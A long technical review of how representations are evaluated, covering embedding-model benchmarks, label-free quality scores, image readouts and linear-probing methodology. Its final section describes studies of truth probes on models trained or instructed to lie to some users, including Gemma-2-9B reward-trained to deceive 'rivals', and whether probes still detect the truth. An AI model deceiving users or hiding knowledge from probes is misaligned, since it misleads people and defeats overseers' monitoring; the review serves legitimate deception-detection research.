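El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee (2026), in *The Embedder's Dilemma*, used 37 datasets based on MTEB to compare 26 embedding models with ten language models that answer in text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best language model, averaged 77.6, and Octen-8B, the best embedding model, averaged 77.2. That difference is well within the statistical noise, but the types of task look quite different:

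| Type | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Best embedding model for this type | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 64.5 | 56.0 | +8.5 (0.2 to 16.8) |
| Classification | 85.2 | 90.8 | −5.6 (−9.2 to −2.4) |
| Clustering | 66.6 | 66.7 | −0.2 (−5.6 to 5.1) |
| STS | 88.5 | 88.8 | −0.3 (−2.2 to 1.8) |
| Pair classification | 83.2 | 87.1 | −3.9 (−13.6 to 5.9) |

Gemini did better on five of the six retrieval datasets. With so few datasets the interval is wide, and the lead is no longer significant after correcting for five comparisons. The classification result is still significant after that correction. There is no clear difference on the last three types, although the interval for pair classification is too wide to show that the two are equally good.

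A plausible explanation for the retrieval result is that an embedding model computes a document's vector before it receives the query, whereas Gemini processed the query together with the entire collection. This was possible because the collections had only 82 to 415 documents. One pass through the benchmark cost $154 with Gemini and $0.11 with Octen-8B.

Retrieval also covers different tasks. In another experiment, El Assadi and colleagues had language models reorder the documents an embedding model had found. On BRIGHT, a benchmark whose queries require reasoning, this raised a strong embedding model's score from 22.3 to 35.1. On the more ordinary queries of BEIR, the embedding model alone scored 63.1, and the best reordered results scored 60.3.

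The classification result partly reflects the extra information available to the embedding models. Their nearest-neighbour classifier could use all the labelled training examples, while the language models got only a description of the task and the names of the labels. El Assadi and colleagues add that leading embedding models have been trained on similar data. They present the study as a comparison of complete systems as people would use them, so it doesn't show which system's internal vectors contain more information about the labels.

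Similar differences exist among the embedding models themselves. SFR-2 ranked ninth overall out of 36 models, but first for both classification and clustering and 33rd for STS.

The overall ranking also depends on how one averages the scores. El Assadi and colleagues average over the five task types, which puts the embedding model Nemotron-8B just ahead of Gemini 3 Flash, by 75.3 to 75.2. Weighting every dataset equally puts Gemini 3 Flash ahead, by 75.7 to 75.5. Task types with a larger spread of scores also have more influence on the ranking. Among the ten best embedding models, retrieval scores span 10.2 points and pair classification scores only 2.1, so retrieval has far more effect on which model comes first.

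### Evidence for a common factor

None of this rules out a general quality that most tasks share. In El Assadi and colleagues' results, the rank correlation between classification and retrieval works out at 0.65 across all 26 embedding models, but about −0.1 across the ten with the best averages. Part of this drop comes from the selection, because a model that is weak at one type of task can only reach the top ten by being strong at another. But people who choose a model from the top of a leaderboard are choosing from a group selected in this way.

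In *BTZSC*, Aarab (2026) found a similar contrast between two sets of classification tasks. The first set is the BTZSC benchmark, which has 22 English datasets on which models classify texts without labelled examples. The readout for an embedding model picks the label whose written description has the highest cosine similarity to the text. Aarab tested the same models on a second set, eight classification datasets from MTEB, also without labelled examples, and compared the two rankings.

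Across all models, Kendall's tau was 0.69, so the two benchmarks put roughly 85% of model pairs in the same order. Among the 11 embedding models, tau was 0.31, which corresponds to agreement on about two thirds of pairs, when chance would give half. With so few models, this result is compatible with no agreement beyond chance ($p \approx 0.22$).

The full list includes models such as the original BERT, which had no training for this kind of matching and did poorly on both benchmarks. Apart from one old baseline, the embedding models scored between 0.55 and 0.62 on BTZSC. Small differences between datasets can reorder models with such close scores. For example, e5-base-v2 shared second place among embedding models on BTZSC but came second to last on the MTEB datasets. Agreement between the benchmarks was almost perfect for the six rerankers, which score a text and a label description together,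 but their BTZSC scores were spread more widely, from 0.42 to 0.72.

Even the figure of 0.69 is weak evidence of general quality across different kinds of task. Both benchmarks test classification with the same readouts and include Banking77, IMDB and MASSIVE's intent labels, which probably raises their agreement.

The structure of the leaderboard gives mixed evidence on whether a representation can be good in general. *BidirLM* (2026) describes how the designers of the current multilingual version used correlations between tasks to remove many of them while preserving the ranking of models, so many tasks must be partly redundant. But they would also be redundant if the tasks fell into several groups of similar tasks, with little in common between the groups.

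*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) looks for such groups with factor analysis, a method that finds a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, whose weighted sums reproduce the correlations between scores. The best number of factors for MTEB was six. This doesn't refute a general quality, because one of the six could still account for most of the variation, but a single number would leave some of that variation out.

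Training objectives are one reason the quality of a representation remains partly task-specific. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (Baidya, 2026) reports that models trained to recognise similar sentences did much worse at retrieval than their results on similarity benchmarks would suggest. A question and its answer can be worded very differently, so training that moves paraphrases closer together won't necessarily move a question closer to its answer.

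Developers can reduce this conflict by having a model compute different vectors for different purposes. Several models in Aarab's study take an instruction or a short prefix before the text, with one prefix for queries and another for documents, so the same sentence can have two vectors. A good average on a leaderboard shows that a model is versatile, but no single set of its vectors has to be good at everything.

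### Scores that need no labels

If general quality exists, it might be measurable from the vectors alone, without labelled data. This would help a company that wants to search its own documents but has no examples of correct results. Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026), in *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, tested three scores of this kind on 25 embedding models and 30 MTEB tasks.

Their best score measures how much a model rearranges its vectors between the input and the last layer. For each of the two layers, they find the main directions in which the vectors vary, using as many directions as it takes to explain 95% of the variance at the last layer. They then compute the angles $\theta_i$ between the two sets of directions and combine them:

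$$d_{0,L} = \sqrt{\sum_i \theta_i^2}$$

Another score measures how well texts keep the same nearest neighbours from one late layer to the next. The third measures how closely the grouping of texts at each layer resembles the grouping at the last. Jiang and colleagues ranked the models by each score and computed the Spearman correlation with their ranking on each task. These are the averages:

| Label-free score | All 30 tasks | Classification | Retrieval | Other |
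|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change from input to last layer | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Stable neighbours in late layers | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Resemblance to the last layer | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.36 |

The correlation for the first score was statistically significant on 28 of the 30 tasks. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.64 means ordering about 73% of pairs correctly. That is useful for discarding weak candidates, but Jiang and colleagues didn't test whether the scores can pick out the best few models or how they compare with other label-free scores. The formula for $d_{0,L}$ adds up more angles for models whose vectors vary in more directions, so part of its success could come simply from the number of directions.

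Measures that use a little more information can correlate much more strongly with task scores. Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, measured how much the nearest neighbours of paired texts overlapped. Across 25 models and five tasks, such measures had correlations of up to 0.97 with task scores. But they require knowing which texts belong together, which in retrieval or translation matching is nearly the same as knowing the right answers. Myntti and colleagues also found that tasks differ in how much they depend on local neighbourhoods, so one geometric measure is unlikely to suit them all.

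Even a score computed without labels favours some tasks over others, as the task priors discussed earlier do. *Information Structure in Mappings* (Conklin, 2025) mentions earlier work in which no existing intrinsic measure could predict a model's behaviour.

Good task scores don't determine the geometry either. In *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks*, Plachouras, Guinot and colleagues (2025) found that image and speech models with similar downstream results differed substantially in how their vectors responded to changes in the input. A vector that stays the same when an image's colours change is invariant to colour, which is helpful for recognising chairs in any colour but useless for finding a red one. Two models can recognise chairs equally well even if only one is suitable for finding the red chair.

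### The same image features under different readouts

Research on images offers a simpler test, because researchers often keep the task fixed and change only the readout. The usual task is to classify ImageNet photographs using a network trained without labels. *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (2026) describes two common readouts, a linear probe and a nearest-neighbour classifier (k-NN). The k-NN classifier finds the 10 or 20 most similar training images by cosine similarity and takes a vote among their labels.

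*Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning* (2025) gives both results for two training methods, DINO and SimSiam. These are the accuracies after 300 passes through the training data:

| Training method and network | Linear probe (%) | k-NN (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DINO, ViT-S/16 | 75.48 | 72.62 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 75.25 | 69.53 |
| SimSiam, ResNet-50 | 70.35 | 61.40 |

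The order is the same in both columns, which supports the idea that a representation can be good in general. But the two DINO networks are almost tied with a linear probe and three points apart with k-NN. Someone who plans to train a classifier could choose either, while someone building an image search has a reason to prefer the one with the higher k-NN score.

Rankings can also change with the evaluation method. *SOCO* (2026) tests whether image features can match corresponding parts of different objects, such as the wheels of two cars. Replacing nearest neighbours with a linear probe trained on 100 pairs of images raised every model's score. The best models stayed the best, but some of the others moved substantially in the ranking. *SOCO* attributes the improvement to the probe's ability to discard features that vary from one object to the next. A model whose vectors contain many such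 features can therefore improve more.

Researchers disagree about which readout to trust. *Why Prototypes Collapse* (2025) reports that linear probes are very sensitive to their training settings, and that with DINO's settings its own models did much worse than their k-NN results suggested. Other groups try from 30 to more than 100 settings. The paper therefore recommends k-NN, which is reasonable for comparing frozen vectors but also favours the method it introduces. k-NN also requires choosing the number of neighbours, and researchers commonly try several and report the best result.

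Fine-tuning trains the whole network on the labelled images, so its result shows how good a starting point the network is. *Self-Organizing Visual Prototypes for Non-Parametric Representation Learning* (2025) applied k-NN, linear probes and fine-tuning to the same models, and found that its new training method improved results mainly under k-NN. This makes sense if the method mostly improves how the vectors are arranged, because the weights learned by a linear probe can partly compensate for a poor arrangement, and fine-tuning can replace it.

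### When an average can guide a choice

An average is most useful to someone who doesn't yet know the task or who needs one model for many tasks. El Assadi and colleagues' results support this use. Octen-8B has the best average of the embedding models, and it scores within 1.6 points of the best embedding model on each of the five types. This comparison slightly overstates how well the average works, because it uses the same scores to choose the model and to evaluate it, but choosing a generalist seems to sacrifice little performance.

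A model can trail the best one by much more on a particular dataset. On one that requires grouping biology preprints by subject, Octen-8B scored 61.6 and the best embedding model scored 77.3. This gap isn't apparent even from Octen-8B's average for clustering, which is respectable.

An average can therefore narrow a long list of candidates if the cut-off isn't too strict. Choosing among the remaining models requires a sample of the actual task, and the test should use the same readout as the finished system. If the system will search by cosine similarity, a model's high score with a trained classifier is weak evidence that it will do well.

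## What it means for a linear probe to find a concept

Unlike someone choosing an embedding model, researchers who train a probe usually want to learn about the model that produced the activations. If a linear probe can predict from the activations whether a text expresses ambition, they often conclude that the model encodes ambition. A high score alone doesn't justify that conclusion, because the probe itself, the words of the text or the choice of labels may explain the score.

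### A probing experiment, step by step

Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, built probes for four concepts, including ambition and envy. To make labelled texts, they took passages of one to three sentences from old books and had GPT-4o rewrite each one twice with the same sentence structure, once with the concept and once without. In one pair, a man aims to reach a million followers and a woman needs her followers to see something. A prompted language model then relabelled every text, and they kept only the pairs whose two texts got opposite labels. This left 11,854 texts for ambition. The labelling model agreed with people on just over 90% of a hand-checked sample, so some labels are probably wrong.

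Next, the researchers choose a layer and a token. Llama-3-8B, one of the models they tested, has 32 layers, and each produces an activation vector of 4,096 numbers per token. A common choice is the last token, because the model computes its activation from the whole text. The alternative is to average the activations of all tokens. The researchers run the model on every text and store the chosen vectors, leaving the model unchanged.

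They then fit the probe to the training texts, usually by logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. If $h_i$ is the stored vector for text $i$, the probe gives the concept a probability of $\sigma(w \cdot h_i + b)$. Write $p_i$ for the probability it gives to the correct label. Fitting means finding the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

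Without the penalty, a probe with 4,096 weights can fit almost any labelling of a few thousand texts. Researchers choose the penalty's strength $\lambda$ using a separate validation set.

Finally, they test the probe on texts not used to fit it. With the last token, the ambition probe was right on 81% of test texts at layer 1, 91% at layer 15 and 92% at layer 32.

### What a high score establishes

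A score of 91% shows that ambition, as labelled here, is linearly decodable, meaning that some weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers at layer 15 predicts the labels on new texts made in the same way. It doesn't show which of the properties that go along with the label the probe responds to, or whether the model uses any of them. When Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) removed the features behind a probe's score in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, the score fell but the model's next token mostly stayed the same.

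Saying that "the model encodes ambition" usually implies three things beyond the probe's accuracy, even when no one claims that the model uses the information. These are that the probe didn't learn to recognise ambition by itself, that the words of the text wouldn't have been enough without the model's processing, and that the information is in a form the model's later layers could read. Each of these can be false even when the probe's accuracy is high.

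### Control tasks

A probe with enough weights might memorise which label goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech, out of 45 possible tags, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "love" might always be tagged as a preposition. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can only solve it by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

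They define selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large neural network scores a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real tags, but it can also learn almost any arbitrary tagging, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe's accuracy is open to the same doubt, since it memorised random tags for most of the words. Shrinking the neural network's hidden layer helped limit memorisation, but dropout, the most popular way of restraining such probes, didn't do so reliably.

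High selectivity isn't always compatible with high accuracy. On the task of finding the word that another word grammatically depends on, a neural network scored 92.3% and a simpler bilinear probe 89.0%, but the network scored even higher on the control task (93.0%). Hewitt and Liang conclude that the simpler probe probably can't extract some information about sentence structure, so researchers who chose a probe only for its selectivity would miss that information.

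A control task works best when built around the shortcut a probe is most likely to take. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, use selectivity to follow what becomes decodable during a model's training. When their target depends on two or three successive words, they assign random labels to whole sequences instead of single words. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes predict whether an activation from a written chain of reasoning will help a model when researchers insert it into another run. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. The control shuffles the true labels among activations at the same position. Probes trained on the true labels outperform this control by an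 average of 0.284 in AUROC for one model and 0.263 for another, so they detect more than position.

Some controls can't show whether a probe has memorised its training labels. Abdelwahab and colleagues trained probes on randomly shuffled labels, tested them on the true labels and found an accuracy of about 50%. They take this as evidence that their probes didn't learn the concepts by themselves. But any probe would score about 50% on this test, even one that memorises everything, because shuffled labels carry no information about the true ones. In Hewitt and Liang's control, the random labels stay the same in training and testing, so a probe that memorises them scores higher.

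Another of their checks is more convincing because it used a probe too small to memorise much. They compressed the activations at layer 15 to their 40 main directions of variation, which left the probe with 40 weights to fit to about 8,300 training texts, and it still got 78% right.

Researchers can also derive a probe without training a classifier. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, fitted a formula that builds a sentence's vector from its parts, such as "actor" as subject and "chef" as object. Inverting the formula gives a linear readout for each role, and these readouts did about as well as trained probes. This suggests that the vectors have the structure the probes appear to find, but Zhang and McCoy had to specify which words fill which roles, and the sentences all followed one template.

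### Description length

Accuracy does not measure how hard it is for a probe to extract the labels from the activations. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this by treating the probe as a way to compress the labels. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The measure is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels.

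In the version they call the online code, the sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels. The sender uses its predictions to encode the next block, at a cost of $-\log_2 p$ bits for a label to which the probe gave the probability $p$. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat this, roughly doubling the amount of data each time. With $K$ possible labels and blocks ending at $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S$, the total is

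$$t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

where $\theta_i$ stands for the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the activations, the probe predicts well after a few examples and the remaining labels cost little. If it has to memorise them word by word, the code stays long. A second version, the variational code, charges directly for the probe's weights, and it gave similar results.

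These are the online code's results for a large neural network probe on ELMo, with Hewitt and Liang's two kinds of tag:

| ELMo layer | Real tags, accuracy (%) | Random tags, accuracy (%) | Real tags, kilobits | Random tags, kilobits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. Each word has the same vector in every sentence there, which makes it easier to memorise one tag per word but harder to tag a word like "love", which can be a noun or a verb. The code length still separates the two tasks, since the random tags take nearly twice as many bits. In eight of ten probe designs, accuracy at layer 0 was higher on the random tags, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

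### Whether a stronger probe is a better probe

So far, a powerful probe has looked like a problem. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue the opposite. If probing means finding out how much information an activation $R$ contains about a property $T$, the quantity to estimate is the mutual information $I(T;R)$. Let $H(T)$ be the uncertainty about the property before seeing the activation, and $L_q$ the average log loss of a probe $q$. Then

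$$H(T) - L_q = I(T;R) - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q)\big]$$

The last term measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. Apart from sampling error, every probe therefore underestimates the information, and the best probe underestimates it least. On this view it makes no sense to handicap a probe. Nor does it make sense to ask whether the representation encodes the property or the probe learned the task, because a probe can only learn the task from the activations if they contain the information.

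Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. Random tags make the task unnatural, because no word is ever ambiguous and the best solution is pure memorisation. Maximising selectivity therefore favours probes that memorise poorly, although memorising words is part of knowing a language.

The argument is valid, but the same paper shows it implies that a perfect probe would teach us about the language and nothing about BERT, the language model tested. The paper assumes that BERT never gives two different sentences the same vectors. Each sentence can then be recovered from its vectors, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself.

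Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 probes for each estimate, kept the best, and compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. BERT left less uncertainty about part-of-speech tags than fastText in only five of eleven languages. In Basque it left more, 0.36 bits against 0.29. BERT's true mutual information with the tags can't be lower than fastText's, since BERT's vectors determine the word and therefore its fastText vector. Pimentel and colleagues explain that their probes couldn't learn to recover the word from the limited training data. Even their strongest probes were therefore partly measuring how easy the information was to extract, and the researchers call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

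Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, reply that the goal of probing was never to measure mutual information. They propose measuring usable information, as defined by Xu and colleagues, instead. BERT can increase the information that a linear probe can use without adding any information to the sentence.

Despite this reply, Pimentel's advice to use the best probe still holds within a family of readouts, because a badly trained linear probe underestimates what linear probes can extract. But moving from linear probes to neural networks changes the quantity being measured rather than improving the estimate of it. The definition doesn't specify which family to use, so choosing linear probes requires a separate reason.

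Usable information also clarifies what selectivity can show. A control task gives each word a fixed random tag, so activations that contain the word also determine its tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) uses this to object to control tasks. Its prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, although other tests suggested that the probe itself learned little. A high control score can therefore come from the representation as well as from the probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey that recommends control tasks, overstates their value when it takes high selectivity to show that a representation genuinely encodes a property. High selectivity rules out one way of memorising labels, but the probe may still rely on information that was already plain from the words.

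### What the words alone reveal

To measure what a model's processing adds to the representation of a single word's properties, researchers usually train a baseline probe on the layer-0 vector and subtract its score from that of a probe on a later layer. Hewitt and colleagues point out a flaw in this method. If a layer encoded only the parts of speech that depend on context, and discarded those that are obvious from the word, a probe on it would score below the baseline even though the layer contains exactly the information that the layer-0 vector lacks.

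Their solution, conditional probing, gives the baseline vector $B$ to both probes:

$$\mathrm{Perf}([B;\,R]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B;\,0])$$

Conditional probing trains one probe on the baseline $B$ together with the activation $R$, and another on $B$ together with a row of zeros. The difference in their performance measures what the activation adds to the baseline. In the language model RoBERTa, simply subtracting the baseline's score from the activation's suggests that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Conditional probing shows that the information that fades is mostly what was already available at layer 0, while the information that depends on context persists through much later layers.

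For a property of a whole text, the baseline has to see all the words. Abdelwahab and colleagues averaged the layer-0 vectors of all the tokens in each text, before any layer had combined them, and trained a probe on the result. It detected ambition with an accuracy of 87%. A linear probe on an average is very simple:

$$w \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e_j\Big) + b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (w \cdot e_j) + b$$

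The probe gives each token $e_j$ a fixed score, regardless of the surrounding tokens, and averages the scores, so word order makes no difference. A list of words scored by how ambitious they sound would work the same way.

This changes how impressive the result from layer 15 looks. With the last token alone, accuracy at layer 0 is close to 50%, because that token carries almost no information about the text. The model's layers seem to add 41 points over this baseline, but only four over the averaged word vectors. The word vectors are also learned in training, so their 87% accuracy does show something about the model. But it may show only that words like "aim" and "goal" have similar vectors, which requires far less than inferring ambition from what a sentence means.

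Abdelwahab and colleagues argue that averaging fails on longer texts. They wrote stories of 32 sentences in which only two sentences express the concept. At layer 13, the output of the last-token probe rises in those two sentences and falls afterwards. When they averaged the layer-13 activations of all the words up to each point, the pattern disappeared. By that layer, however, the model has already processed the words. The failure shows that averaging over a long story dilutes the two sentences, but it leaves open whether the words in those sentences are enough to detect the concept. A fairer baseline would average the layer-0 vectors of the current sentence only.

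A network with random weights is another useful baseline, since it mixes the words of a sentence without having learned how. Voita and Titov randomised all of ELMo's weights above the word vectors (layer 0). On a larger set of part-of-speech data, a probe scored 91.3% on the word vectors, 95.7% on the first layer of the random network and 97.8% on the first layer of the trained one. Two thirds of the improvement over the word vectors therefore came from mixing in neighbouring words, without any training of the layer that mixed them.

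### The Othello board

The main reason to prefer linear probes is that the model's layers start by taking weighted sums of the activations they receive. If a weighted sum reveals a concept, a single neuron in the next layer could detect it. A neural network probe may find the concept by a calculation that the model never performs. But work on the board game Othello showed that restricting the probe to weighted sums has a drawback.

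In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million random Othello games, written as lists of moves. They gave it neither the rules nor a representation of the board, yet its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. They then trained probes to predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20.4%, not much better than the 26.7% on an untrained network. Neural network probes had error rates as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

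In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed only the labels, from black, white and empty to "mine", "yours" and "empty". The model predicts moves for both players in turn, so the next move depends on which discs belong to the player about to move. With the new labels, a linear probe on the same network reached 99.6% accuracy. With the old labels, they report 75.0% for the best linear probe and 98.7% for the best neural network probe.

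The four-point example explains why a linear probe can tell whether a disc is "mine" or "yours" but not whether it is black or white. Suppose one direction in the activations is positive for "mine" and negative for "yours", and another is positive when black is to move and negative when white is. A disc is black exactly when the two signs agree, and a weighted sum could do no better than guessing whether two signs agree. A neural network probe can combine the two directions nonlinearly, so it finds the colours.

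The figure of 75% fits this explanation. About 53% of the squares in the data are empty. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would be right $0.53 + 0.47/2 \approx 77\%$ of the time.

Both original results were correct, but neither describes the model well. The linear probes' failure showed that the colours weren't linearly decodable, but it didn't rule out a linear representation of the board. The neural networks' success showed that the information was there, but the networks had partly computed the colours themselves. When a linear probe fails, the researcher may have picked the wrong labels, and there is no complete list of labels to try.

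Searching for labels until a probe works could also turn up a pattern the model doesn't use. Nanda and colleagues therefore tested their directions by adding them to the activations to flip a disc. The model's predictions then averaged 0.10 errors against the altered board, compared with 2.72 without this change.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found a linear representation of the board even in a network with a single layer, so a high probe score doesn't imply that a long computation produced the representation. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tests larger models, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and reports further evidence that they learn the board.

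### Sparse autoencoder features as inputs

If the right labels are hard to guess, one might look for them in the model's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. The weights are called latents, and many of them respond to something recognisable, such as mentions of living rooms. A probe that uses a handful of suitable latents might need fewer examples than one that uses thousands of raw activation values.

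Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, using activations from Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared this with five ordinary methods applied to the raw activations, including logistic regression and nearest neighbours.

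The researchers chose the method with the best validation score for each task, once with autoencoder probes among the options and once without, and compared the test results. Choosing by test score would have favoured whichever method had the most variants. With plenty of balanced data, an autoencoder probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including these probes slightly lowered the average test score. Including them also didn't help when examples were scarce or one class was rare. In direct comparisons, plain logistic regression did better than the autoencoder probes when some labels were wrong and when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language.

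On these tasks, any gain in usability from the sparse autoencoders was apparently too small to make up for the information lost in selecting latents, though in principle an autoencoder could make the information in an activation more usable. The result concerns particular autoencoders and two language models, so better autoencoders might do better.

Sparse features may also help explain why a probe works, even if they don't make it more accurate. In 2026, Palit and colleagues traced a probe's score back to a related kind of feature, which describes a layer's computation instead of its activation. Statistics about the resulting networks of features predicted how accurate probes would be at different layers, with a rank correlation of 0.91 across four concepts in a small model. For monitoring, Abdelwahab and colleagues give a practical reason to prefer plain probes, because researchers can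 choose a probe's concept in advance but can't choose which concepts an autoencoder will find.

### Baselines for a probing claim

Someone who says that a model encodes a concept should report these results next to the probe's own score:

- The score of the same kind of probe on control labels that stay fixed between training and testing. The labels should follow the likeliest shortcut, such as the word, the word pair or the position.
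- The score on layer-0 vectors, taken from the word itself for a property of words and averaged over the passage for a property of texts. A probe that gets these vectors and the activation together shows what the activation adds.
- The score on the same network with random weights.
- The spread between training runs. In Voita and Titov's experiments, ELMo's first layer was ahead of the second by 97.48% to 97.31% with one random seed and behind by 97.38% to 97.48% with another.
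- If a linear probe fails, the score of a small neural network probe. If that succeeds, other labels may be worth trying before anyone concludes that the representation isn't linear.

How much of this is necessary depends on the claim. A company that only wants an inexpensive detector for ambition can skip most of it, but the detector still needs to be accurate on the texts the company will use it on, which may differ from those in the test set.

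## Which property a probe has learned from its dataset

A probe can pass these checks and still have learned a different property from the one its name suggests. Control tasks can show that it hasn't memorised arbitrary labels, but several real properties may fit the dataset's labels. The labelled dataset is the probe's downstream task and its only source of information about what the researcher meant by "true" or "deceptive".

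Suppose someone trains a truth probe on sentences put to a speaker called Anna. She agrees that Paris is in France and rejects the claim that Paris is in Spain. If she is right about every sentence, "true" and "Anna agrees" give the same labels, so training on either one produces the same probe. Only sentences she is wrong about can show which property the probe learned. If she thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia, a truth probe should score "Canberra is the capital of Australia" above "Sydney is the capital of Australia", and an agreement probe should do the opposite.

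The four-point example shows how a probe can learn the wrong property. The first coordinate is positive when Anna agrees with the sentence, and the second is positive when the sentence is true. Suppose the training set contains only $a=(3,\,0.3)$, a true sentence she agrees with, and $d=(-3,\,-0.3)$, a false one she rejects. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights gives weights proportional to $a-d=(6,\,0.6)$. With weights of 6 and 0.6, the false sentence she agrees with, $b=(3,\,-0.3)$, scores 17.82, and the true sentence she rejects, $c=(-3,\,0.3)$, scores −17.82. The probe has learned agreement because agreement has the larger effect on the vectors, even though the second coordinate separates true from false perfectly. If the training set also includes $b$ and $c$ with their correct labels, the difference between the class averages becomes $(0,\,0.6)$, and the probe relies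 on truth alone.

### A truth probe in two contexts

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) created this situation in language models. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell the true bit to a user who claims to be an ally, and the opposite to a user who claims to be a rival. The prompt also assigns a letter to each value, and this assignment changes from trial to trial, so the letter the model is about to write doesn't by itself reveal the bit.

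In ally trials, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. A probe trained only on ally trials is therefore both a truth probe and a required-answer probe. In rival trials, the two properties are always opposite, so the probe's AUROCs for them on these trials must add up to 1.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals in every test trial, and then fitted probes to its last layer. Probes trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in rival trials. They still separated the two values almost perfectly, but in reverse order, so the low score does not by itself show that the model had learned to hide the truth. Probes trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations.

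Reversing the first probe wouldn't achieve this, because it would then be wrong about allies. As with the colours of the Othello discs, no weighted sum of the two relevant properties (the required answer and the user's role) gives the true bit. The activations must contain something more from which a linear probe can recover the bit.

The experiment has two weaknesses. The probes trained on both contexts had about twice as many examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the labels. The prompt also states the bit, so the probes may have detected a copy of it. Jayabahu therefore ran another test in which a model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. A probe trained on both contexts was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in deeper layers, which suggests that it detected a result the model had computed. However, this model was only instructed to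 deceive, and it lied in only some of the rival trials. A direction learned from the stated bit also did badly when applied to the computed one, with an AUROC as low as 0.282, so training on both contexts didn't produce a general truth detector.

A probe trained on ambiguous labels can still learn the intended property. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. The truth and the model's output match on Alice's prompts, so a probe trained on those prompts could have learned either. In the middle layers, the probes usually still tracked the truth on Bob's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the AUROC gap between truthful and untruthful contexts.

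The layer may explain part of the difference from Jayabahu's main result. In several of Jayabahu's models, the ally-trained probes also ranked the true bit perfectly at earlier layers and reversed only at later ones. But someone with only truthful examples can't tell at which layer the reversal begins. In one of Jayabahu's comparisons, two probes were perfectly accurate on held-out ally trials but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials.

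### Truth, self-judgement and obedience

In ordinary data, whether an answer is true may be mixed up with whether the model itself agrees with it. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) had four models answer questions about maths and films several times, and kept one correct and one incorrect answer to each question. Lu then asked the model, in a separate prompt, whether it believed each answer, and kept only pairs in which the model was fairly confident about both answers. Lu used activations from the end of the answer, before the model had seen the question about belief.

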